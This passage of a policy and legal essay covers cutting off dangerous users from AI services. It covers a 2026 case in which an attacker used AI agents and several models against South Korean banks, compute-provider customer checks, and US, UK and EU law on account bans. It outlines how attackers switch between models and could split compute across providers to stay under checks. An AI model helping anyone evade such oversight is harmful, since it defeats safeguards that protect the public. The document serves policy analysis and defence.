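Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole data from several South Korean financial firms. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, at least nine banks had reported attacks or been named as targets in local news. Shinhan Bank said the personal information of about 25,000 customers was compromised. It isn't clear how many of these attacks the same person carried out.

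The American security company CrowdStrike published a report on one attacker on 7 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* quotes its conclusion that AI tools let one person carry out "multiple intrusions within a short time span". The attacker had combined products from several sources:

- ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates break-in tests. It isn't a model and has to connect to one.
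- DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model, which did most of the work behind ARTEX. He probably reached it through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*.
- GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and xAI's Grok 4.6, a commercial one. He used both in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

CrowdStrike also says he asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, as it did here, so the published accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's own model answered.

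ARTEX's page tells users not to test it on live systems, but this evidently didn't stop the attacker. Anthropic could have banned him, but his main model would have kept working. If DeepSeek had cut off the reseller, another company could have hosted the same weights. No single company could have taken away all his tools, although several acting together could have slowed him down.

He apparently used a hosted copy of DeepSeek even though the weights were free to download. Using a hosted model is easier than running a large one at home, and a company that hosts an open model can still monitor and ban its customers. Denying access can therefore still be useful when weights are open, provided that hosts are willing to refuse someone and attackers prefer convenience.

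Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar pattern in another attacker, who relied on DeepSeek to choose targets and launch attacks. He had also configured four other Chinese models and made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, apparently to see which tools he preferred. If one service bans such a person, he can still use the others.

CrowdStrike found the chat histories of the attacker in the Korean case because he had left his files exposed on the internet. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues from this that an identity register for AI users would have done no better. That fairly describes how CrowdStrike traced him, but a verified account might still have helped confirm his identity. One session contained a request for a CV for a 26-year-old from Guangdong. CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably the attacker's own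 but can't be sure. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists his identity, the full extent of the breaches and the amount of stolen data as unconfirmed.

He seems to have wanted money, and none of the reports mentions a wish to cause mass harm. But the case shows how easily one person can switch between models, and someone with a catastrophic aim could do the same.

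### Customer checks by computing providers

Large open models need specialised chips that few individuals own, so most people who want to run one have to rent. A cloud provider could refuse them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government should make providers check their largest customers. The scheme would work like this:

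1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the total without looking at the customer's data.
2. The provider watches for customers approaching the threshold, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent. A customer who reaches it without having passed the check loses access.
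3. For the check, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and compares the answers with official registers. It also asks what the computing power is for.
4. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need.
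5. The government can order the provider to pause or stop serving a customer. Organisations on the Entity List would need a licence to go above the threshold.
6. The provider keeps records and goes on monitoring, in case the customer's use no longer fits the stated purpose.

A provider that rents out chips or hosts a model can cut off a customer's access, which it can't do after selling the chips or publishing the model. For this reason, Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers towards other suppliers.

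They also wanted serious fines. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting.

### The threshold problem

Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would miss some dangerous models, including specialised biological ones that need little computing power. A threshold low enough to catch these would cover so many ordinary customers that the information collected would be of little use. They also expect models of the same ability to need fewer operations as training becomes more efficient, and they want the government to review the threshold regularly.

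Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training Kimi K2.5, a much more capable open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 28 per cent as many. Egan and Heim note that experiments during development can bring a developer's total to two to four times the final training run. For Kimi K2.5, that would be between about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁵, so a threshold set at GPT-4's training run might never have applied to it, even with those experiments counted.

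A customer could also split the work among providers. Someone who buys 40 per cent of the threshold from each of three providers has 120 per cent of it, but no provider sees enough to trigger even the first warning. Bank customers did the same by splitting up their cash deposits. Providers could catch this by sharing information, although competition law may limit what they can share. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster of connected chips, which makes splitting a training run awkward.

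It is much less awkward for someone who only wants to use a finished model, because each copy runs separately. Egan and Heim left this kind of use, which matters most for Marek, out of their proposal. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. AISI's simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, less than a millionth of that. Any threshold low enough to catch Marek would also catch many small businesses, most of them harmless.

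If Marek announced his plan to a model running on rented chips, the provider wouldn't know, and perhaps nobody else would either. Egan and Heim designed the scheme so that providers wouldn't need to read customers' data, and some cloud services make reading it technically impossible. Companies that host open models as a chat service or API are better placed to notice such a statement, because the requests pass through their own systems.

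Even a perfect check on rented chips would work for only a limited time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year or less. In the earlier example, where a capability appears in a closed model in January and an open one in July, Marek might be able to run a model with that capability on a powerful home computer by the following January. The developer would have delayed him by six months, and the cloud provider could delay him by about six more. Epoch AI's finding concerns general performance, though, and the delay could be longer for skills that small models are bad at.

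### The American cloud rule

The US government had already begun work on a broader rule. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The department's January 2024 proposal would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, verify the identity of foreign customers, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

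The proposed identity check had no computing threshold, so it would have covered someone renting a single server. It is therefore more relevant than Egan and Heim's scheme to the Korean attacker, who used at least two servers, one of them in Hong Kong. But it would have helped only if he had rented them from an American provider or its reseller. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two approaches, with a light check for everyone and a thorough one above the threshold.

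The reporting duty for AI training came from a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but by the end of 2025 the department still hadn't issued a final rule. In May 2025 it warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or certain other countries will use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs for them to look into.

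Bills in Congress have focused on China. One from July 2023 would have banned providers from giving customers in China or Macau remote access to export-controlled chips, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, the export control bill mentioned earlier. To obey it, providers would need to know who their customers were, even though it isn't a customer-check law.

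Open models have had less attention. The White House reviews some closed models for hacking risks under a voluntary framework. According to The Next Web, the framework reportedly did not yet cover open models in August 2026.

Under the 2024 proposal, Marek, as a foreigner, would have had to prove his identity before renting an American server, and could have used his Slovak passport. An American with the same plan would have had to give a name and address, but the provider would have had to check only that the customer wasn't foreign.

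## Legal limits on denial by opinion, affiliation or nationality

An American company can usually turn away a customer for any reason that no statute forbids. The First Amendment protects free speech only against the government, so OpenAI wouldn't violate a user's constitutional rights by closing their account because a reviewer disliked their opinions.

A private company isn't bound by the First Amendment just because it is large and open to the public. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative publisher argued that YouTube had become a public forum and therefore had to respect free speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. A chatbot company would have an even easier case, because its users don't address the public.

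The best-known complaint about a political ban came from Real America's Voice, a conservative American television network. RedState's *So It Begins* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the network's paid account without warning, citing "Election Interference". The network said it didn't know what it had done wrong and that its staff had used ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding. OpenAI then restored the account, called the closure a mistake and apologised.

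RedState is a partisan outlet, and it relied on reporting by Just the News, whose programme the network broadcasts. The story offers no evidence that OpenAI acted on the network's politics. OpenAI could mistakenly apply a rule against election interference to any outlet that constantly covers elections. If OpenAI had refused to restore the account, the network would have had no First Amendment claim. It could have argued breach of contract, although the terms give OpenAI a lot of discretion, or looked for a statute that protects political views.

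### When officials are behind the ban

The First Amendment applies if the government pushes a company into banning a customer. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, and after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated breaches by Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

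The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if the NRA could prove it. Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line as one between trying to "convince" a company and "coercing" it. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* notes that Justice Sotomayor compared the facts with those of *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

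To distinguish coercion from persuasion, courts look at the official's words and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A senator who calls on OpenAI in a speech to ban members of Marek's anti-industrial group is using persuasion. If a regulator promises to drop an investigation once OpenAI bans them, that is coercion, and an American member could sue the regulator. OpenAI would still normally count as a private company.

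These cases are hard to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, people whose posts had disappeared from social media blamed pressure from the Biden administration. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the harm. A banned chatbot user who gets no explanation would have the same problem. The NRA won at the Supreme Court, but the appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

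In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning would probably also defeat a claim by Marek, a Slovak in Leeds. Foreigners living in the United States do have free speech rights, but the courts let the federal government treat them differently from citizens in many immigration and national security matters. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic could have tested the limits of that power, but no reported decision has settled whether the directive was lawful.

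The government can also press a developer to drop limits on use. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

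Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was retaliation for speech. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against it in a parallel case in September. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety. But Anthropic had made those arguments for years, and the department had still given it a $200 million contract. He concluded that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term had caused the breach, and that the department was free to stop dealing with a supplier it thought risky. The third judge thought no statute authorised the department's action, so didn't decide the free speech question. The government's appeal in the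 California case was still pending in October.

The Washington court considers a developer's refusal to allow the government a particular use to be a position in a contract negotiation, even when the developer's reasons are moral. That leaves open whether the government could force the developer to serve it. The Secretary of Defense threatened to use the Defense Production Act to do so, but did not try.

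### Bans that a court orders

A judge is part of the government, so a court order to ban someone raises questions that a company's own ban does not. The clearest example is *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her filing says OpenAI's systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and OpenAI banned it. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised to him. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that, according to the complaint, the reviewer had chat logs containing the names of people the man was targeting.

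Police later arrested him on four felony charges, including one over a bomb threat. A criminal court found him mentally unfit and committed him to a hospital, then ordered his release because the state had been slow to transfer him there. OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts again. In April 2026 San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered that they stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

OpenAI objected that this might violate the man's right to free speech. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use most social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose research assistant attended the hearing, thinks the concern is serious. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), he points out that the man was not a party to the case and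 had no chance to speak. The judge reportedly didn't discuss the point. Volokh adds that OpenAI could have cut the man off on its own initiative without any First Amendment problem.

xAI has asked for a court-ordered ban itself. It is suing a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using its chatbot, Grok, to try to make sexual images of children, and it wants damages and a permanent order keeping him off the service. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Suing a Grok User for Damages*, the company says it suspended 52,222 accounts during 2026, so it plainly doesn't need a judge's permission. But someone who ignores a company's ban risks only another closed account, whereas someone who ignores a court order can face a fine or jail. The free speech objection is weaker here than in *Doe*, because the man can defend himself and the order would cover one company's product.

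### Whether a state could forbid political bans

If a state prohibited AI companies from banning people for their opinions, the companies would argue that the law violated their own right to free speech, and they would cite the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). That case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media companies moderate posts. The Texas law prohibited removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint.

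The Court compared the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube to a newspaper. By choosing and ranking other people's posts, the companies create an expressive product of their own, and a state can't try to balance public debate by making them carry posts they object to. This holds even though the companies accept nearly all posts.

But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything else the laws covered. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the Court suggested that direct messages might be different because a company that merely transmits a message may not be expressing anything. A chatbot conversation is private, like a direct message, but the company's model writes half of it, so a chatbot fits neither description well.

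Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends to AI. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the ruling protects a company's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails. He writes for TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, reads the ruling narrowly and ties the protection to guidelines that people at the company wrote. A concurring opinion by Justice Barrett supports the narrower reading. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her view that an algorithm enforcing a human decision has the same protection as the decision. She was less sure that the protection applies when a company tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the judgement to the tool.

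Both readings mainly concern what a service expresses, which is separate from who may have an account. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Hurley* (1995), one of the precedents behind *Moody*, when it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group that wanted to march under its own banner. The organisers hadn't tried to stop gay people from marching with other groups, and the Court treated the dispute as one about the banner's message. By analogy, a state might be unable to make a chatbot praise a political party but able to stop the developer from refusing accounts to the party's members. No court has decided this for an AI service.

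### American anti-discrimination law

Several statutes already prohibit refusing customers on particular grounds. No reported decision applies any of these four to a ban from a chatbot.

| Law | Relevant grounds | Whom it protects | Whether it reaches an online AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 | Race and ethnicity; citizenship, in some courts | People within US jurisdiction | Probably, because it covers contracts generally |
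| Title II | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Customers of hotels, restaurants, places of entertainment and the like | Probably not |
| Unruh Act (California) | Race, religion, national origin, citizenship and others; perhaps political belief | People within California's jurisdiction | Probably, because courts have applied it to online businesses |
| Human Rights Act (District of Columbia) | Race, religion, national origin, membership or support of a political party and others | People in the District | Probably, since a change in 2022 |

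Congress enacted what is now Section 1981 in 1866 to give freed slaves the same right to make contracts as white citizens. An account with OpenAI is a contract, so the company couldn't refuse someone for being Black or ethnically Chinese. A rejected customer would have to prove that the company would have served them but for their race, which is difficult if the only evidence is a one-line email. The statute doesn't cover discrimination based on politics or religion.

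Courts disagree about whether 42 U.S.C. § 1981 stops a private company from discriminating by citizenship. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in 1987 that it doesn't. The Ninth Circuit took a broader view in 2024, when it let an American sue Meta for allegedly preferring foreign workers on visas. A Slovak living in San Francisco might therefore have a claim against a developer that served only Americans, while one living in Houston might not. Marek, who is in Leeds, couldn't use the statute.

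Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on religion as well as race, but only in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. A Muslim subscriber sued America Online under it over harassment in the company's chat rooms. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room was not a "place" under the statute, and a chatbot does not seem to be one either.

California's Unruh Act is much wider, covering "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". A successful claimant can collect at least $4,000 for each violation. The Act's list of protected characteristics includes citizenship and immigration status but not politics, though the state's courts treat the list as examples. In *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), the California Supreme Court mentioned political affiliation among the grounds on which a business may not arbitrarily exclude people.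 The case was about a landlord who refused families with children, so the remark isn't a ruling. Later decisions describe the protected traits as including personal beliefs, which would help someone banned for how they voted.

California's Unruh Act clearly applies to online services. Square, a payment company, had terms that excluded bankruptcy lawyers, and one of them sued without ever opening an account. In that case, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that a person can sue after visiting a website intending to use the service and finding a term that excludes them. Later, in *Liapes v. Facebook*, an appeals court let a claim proceed over advertisements that Facebook had not shown to people of certain ages. On Techdirt's *unruh act* page, the lawyer Cathy Gellis calls the *Liapes* decision nonsensical because an advertisement is expression, not a service. That objection is weaker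 for a chatbot subscription, which looks much more like an ordinary service.

A related section of California law prohibits refusing to deal with a business because of the nationality of its shareholders, directors or employees. Anthropic's ownership rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters and who controls it, not on the owners' nationality. Anthropic would argue that this difference makes the rule lawful, but nobody has tested that argument in court. Neither provision stops a company from turning away someone who threatens to poison a city, because making such a threat isn't a protected characteristic.

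Among these laws, only the District of Columbia's expressly protects political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a political party. A developer couldn't refuse someone for being a Republican, but Marek's group isn't a party, so the law wouldn't protect membership in it. The law used to be hard to apply to websites. In 2020 a federal appeals court threw out a claim by Freedom Watch, a conservative group, against Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple, because under District law a place of public accommodation had to be a physical place. The 2022 change widened the definition to anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, with or without premises there.

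Companies also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims over other people's content. In 2015 a federal court used it to dismiss a Title II claim by a Sikh group whose page Facebook had blocked in India. The court reasoned that deciding whether to keep a user's page online is part of a publisher's job. An AI developer that closes an account is deciding who may use its own product, which generates much of the content itself. It is also unsettled whether Section 230 protects that decision.

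### Where belief ends and a threat begins

The American government must distinguish opinions from threats and incitement before it can punish speech. The Supreme Court set the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

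The test for threats comes from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer. A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. The Court added that the state must prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as a threat of violence.

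Here is how the tests would apply to things Marek might write:

- **"Industrial civilisation should end."** This is an opinion, and the government can't punish it.
- **"Somebody should poison the water one day."** This is advocacy, but it isn't aimed at anything imminent, so the government probably couldn't punish it as incitement.
- **"I am going to poison the water," sent to the mayor.** This could be a true threat if Marek knew how the mayor might take it and sent it anyway.
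- **The same sentence, typed only to a chatbot.** It is much less clear that this is a true threat. Marek may not expect any human being to read it.
- **A request for code to break into the waterworks.** The Constitution doesn't protect speech that is part of carrying out a crime. Whether asking is already a crime would depend on what else he had done.

No appellate decision seems to settle the fourth case, and the Florida prosecution over a diary entry in Claude could raise a similar question.

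The constitutional tests bind the government because it can imprison people. A company that closes an account takes away much less, so it can act on weaker evidence without violating the Constitution. It could still sensibly distinguish opinions from declared intent, which would make its reviewers less likely to ban people for unpopular views.

The imminence requirement is a worse guide for a company because a catastrophic project can take a year, which also makes it a poor test for referrals. The tests would apply more directly if Congress required developers to ban people who praise extinction, because the government would then be restricting speech through the companies. A court would ask whether the speech was incitement, a threat or part of a crime.

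### Protected belief in Britain

British law can protect a customer's opinions against a private company. In England, Wales and Scotland, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits businesses that serve the public from discriminating because of religion or belief, including philosophical belief. The act doesn't specify how far it applies to an American company that serves British customers online, so Marek might first have to argue that it applies.

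Judges decide which beliefs qualify using criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson had lost his job at a property company and said it was because of his belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify. In its view, a philosophical belief must:

1. be genuinely held
2. be a belief, and not an opinion based on the present state of the evidence
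3. concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
4. reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance
5. be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights

The fifth criterion excludes fewer beliefs than it seems to. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), which concerned a researcher who believes that people can't change sex, the tribunal said the criterion excludes only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, or those that espouse violence and hatred in the gravest forms. In 2024 the tribunal upheld a decision that one man's English nationalism failed this criterion because it included hostility to Muslims and the view that they should be expelled from Britain.

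No reported British decision seems to deal with the belief that humanity should end, and whether the law protects that belief would probably depend on how humanity is supposed to end. An anti-natalist who thinks people should stop having children, so that humanity dies out peacefully, has a good case for protection. The philosopher David Benatar has defended anti-natalism at book length, which helps show that the belief is cogent, and its subject is clearly weighty. Many people find the belief bleak or offensive, but it involves no violence and leaves everyone free to ignore it.

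A prediction that humanity will die out might fail the second criterion because it is an opinion about evidence. The belief that people should be killed to bring about extinction would almost certainly fail the fifth. A negative utilitarian's view is harder to classify, because he may believe that painlessly ending all life would be good if it were possible, but that it would be wrong for anyone to try. A court might treat this as philosophy or as approval of killing on the largest possible scale, and *Forstater* gives little guidance on which.

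Holding a protected belief wouldn't entitle Marek to keep his account if the company banned him for threatening the water supply. British courts distinguish a belief from the way someone expresses it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may act against an employee for expressing a protected belief in an objectionable way, if the response is proportionate. The case concerned a job, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a customer. The company should easily be able to justify banning someone for announcing an attack, but would find it much harder to justify banning someone for calmly defending anti-natalism.

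A separate law in Northern Ireland protects political opinion in the sale of goods and services, but not approval of violence for political ends connected with Northern Irish affairs. The UK Supreme Court applied it in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), after a bakery refused to make a cake saying "Support Gay Marriage". The bakers won because they objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. A developer whose model declined to write a political slogan could use the same defence, but it would be harder to use if the developer closed the account of everyone who held the opinion.

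### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it hard for a company to keep a record of a customer's politics. Data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs belong to a special category that a company may process only with one of a short list of justifications. These include the person's explicit consent and the fact that the person has obviously made the information public. A company's legitimate interests, which often justify ordinary fraud checks, aren't on the list. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall into this category even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly.

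This affects how a developer should describe a ban. Filing Marek under "anti-civilisation extremist" would record his beliefs, whereas "asked for code to attack a waterworks" records what he did and is more useful to a reviewer. The second description still raises difficulties, because the GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offences. If Marek posted his manifesto on a public forum, the developer could rely on his having published it, which it couldn't do for a private chat. The GDPR's special category of data covers ethnic origin but not nationality as such.

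People also have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human review, give their side and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower if the decision relies on special-category data such as political opinions.

A company can't escape the rule by adding a human who approves everything. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The same year, a Dutch appeals court found that Uber's human review of some drivers' account deactivations had been little more than symbolic. Those drivers lost their income when they lost their accounts. Losing access to a chatbot is less clearly significant, though it might be for a freelance programmer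 who works with one all day. No court has decided this for an AI account.

Users can also ask for the data a company holds about them and for a meaningful explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, although the company can ask a regulator or court to weigh its trade secrets against the user's right to an explanation. A banned user could therefore learn something about the reasons even if the company's appeal process gives none. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. It has since made automated decisions easier to justify, though less so where they rely on sensitive data.

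### Rights to reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more direct rights, but only against certain kinds of service. A *hosting service*, which stores information that users provide, must give reasons when it suspends an account over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. An *online platform* is a host that also spreads users' information to the public. Unless it is a small company, it must offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months after the decision, and must involve qualified staff, not only software, in deciding complaints. The user can then go to an independent dispute body.

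These duties fit some parts of a chatbot service better than others:

| Part of the service | Must give reasons | Must hear complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's public posts on a social network, such as Grok's on X | Yes, if the network suspends the user's account there | Yes |
| A public store for chatbots that users have customised | Probably | Probably |
| Saved private conversations | Arguably, because the company stores what users type | Probably not, because nothing goes to the public |
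| Answering a question | Unclear | Probably not |

OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a very large search engine. Designation brings duties to assess risks, but it wouldn't settle whether a banned user must get reasons, because the duties in the table apply to hosts and platforms. The Court of Justice hasn't decided how the act applies to private chats. If a chatbot is a host, it must also tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life, which could cover Marek's plan.

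EU residents also have some protection against exclusion by nationality. A 2018 regulation prohibits companies from refusing most online services to customers because they are nationals or residents of another member state. A developer could not, for example, serve French customers and refuse Slovak ones because of their nationality. Marek lost some of that protection by moving to Leeds, which is outside the EU.

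American users have no general right of this kind. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* required large platforms to explain some moderation decisions. Two appeals courts disagreed about whether this was too burdensome, and the Supreme Court left the question open. The Texas law probably doesn't cover chatbots anyway, because it applies to services that let users communicate with one another.

### The comparison with banks

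The United States has done more to stop political exclusion in banking. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It covers banks that restrict a customer's access because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities the bank dislikes for political reasons. Banks are supposed to judge each customer on individual, objective evidence of risk.

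The order told bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, because a regulator or a bank could use the phrase to disguise a political objection. It also told them to look for banks that had discriminated and penalise them where the law allowed. The Small Business Administration was to have its lenders try to reinstate customers they had wrongly dropped. The order didn't give customers a new right to sue.

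The order does not apply to AI companies, and a president would find it hard to issue a similar one for them. Banks need charters and deposit insurance, and federal examiners already inspect their decisions, so the government has many ways to make them comply. No agency licenses chatbots in this way. If officials threatened AI companies to make them keep particular customers, the companies could cite *Vullo*. A law passed by Congress would have a firmer basis, but it would raise the questions *Moody* left open.

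The order would also conflict with current practice at Anthropic, whose consumer terms prohibit conduct that could harm the reputation of the company or a third party. Trump told bank regulators to stop using a similar ground. A chatbot company would find it easier to defend a ban based on a user's requests.

Britain has gone further for bank customers. In 2023 Coutts, a private bank, closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. He used his right to see his personal data to obtain an internal file that discussed his political views as well as his value as a customer. The file contradicted reports that the decision was purely commercial, and the head of the bank's parent company resigned. Since April 2026, British banks and payment companies have generally had to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime.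 A similar rule for chatbots would have entitled Real America's Voice to an explanation of what it had supposedly done. The rule would need a similar exception for someone like Marek, so that a developer could close his account immediately without telling him that the police were on their way.

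## The ethics of denying access for what people say or whom they belong to

American law lets a developer turn most people away for their opinions, but a lawful refusal can still be unfair. Four invented applicants help test the moral arguments. A laboratory technician tells the chatbot he is going to release a pathogen. An accountant belongs to a group that wants humanity to die out by having no more children. A philosopher argues that human extinction would be good. An engineer works for a firm whose parent company is in a country the developer excludes. Any of them might want an ordinary account or access to a restricted tier, where the model has fewer safeguards.

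### Complicity

A developer that knowingly helps the technician shares the blame if he then kills people. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who only overlooks a crime may be less than complicit if overlooking it has no effect on the crime.

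*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book that the précis condenses, gives a formula for how much blame a helper bears:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted freely and knew about both the contribution and the wrong. A developer doesn't share the technician's aim of causing an epidemic, so any blame must come from what it contributes. Before his announcement, the developer had no reason to suspect him and so bore no responsibility. Once a reviewer has read the announcement, the developer can't plead ignorance. But it bears no blame for help that contributes nothing to the plan, such as help with a tax return, however terrible the plan is. Complicity is therefore a reason to refuse him anything that might help with the pathogen, but not to refuse him everything. A reviewer may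 struggle to draw that line, because a letter to a laboratory supplier looks like ordinary office work.

If the technician could get the same help from an open-weight model, refusing would save nobody, and someone who cares only about results will think it pointless. Complicity can still be a reason to refuse, because the developer's help would contribute to the crime, even if it were less central than it would be without the alternative.

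With the invented figures used earlier, only about 1 in 200 people who declare such an aim would attempt it. The complicity argument therefore doesn't apply to most of the people the developer refuses, because they would make no attempt for it to be complicit in.

It also becomes less clear if the police ask the developer to leave the technician's account open while they investigate. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) holds that contributing to a wrong is always wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. On that view, the developer could answer a few harmless-looking questions to help the police catch the technician. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema, 2016) argues that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy, which would leave the developer much less room to cooperate with the police.

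### A weaker claim to a dangerous tool

Denying someone access to prevent grave harm is easiest to justify when that person loses little. Someone without access to a restricted biology tier can still use the ordinary model to write letters, learn chemistry and do their job. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting access to a capability is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted.

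One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples is a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed this setting, and the model listed over 40,000 toxins within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such models behind an API that blocks very toxic results, with an approval process for people who need them, such as researchers working on countermeasures. A legitimate toxicologist would have to apply and wait, but that inconvenience is small compared with the benefit of making chemical weapons harder to design.

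They also propose a way to compare a restriction's benefits and costs, by multiplying four ratios:

- the number of misuses to the number of legitimate uses
- the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use
- the share of misuses that the restriction catches to the share of uses it catches by mistake
- its effect on the misuses it catches to its effect on the uses it catches

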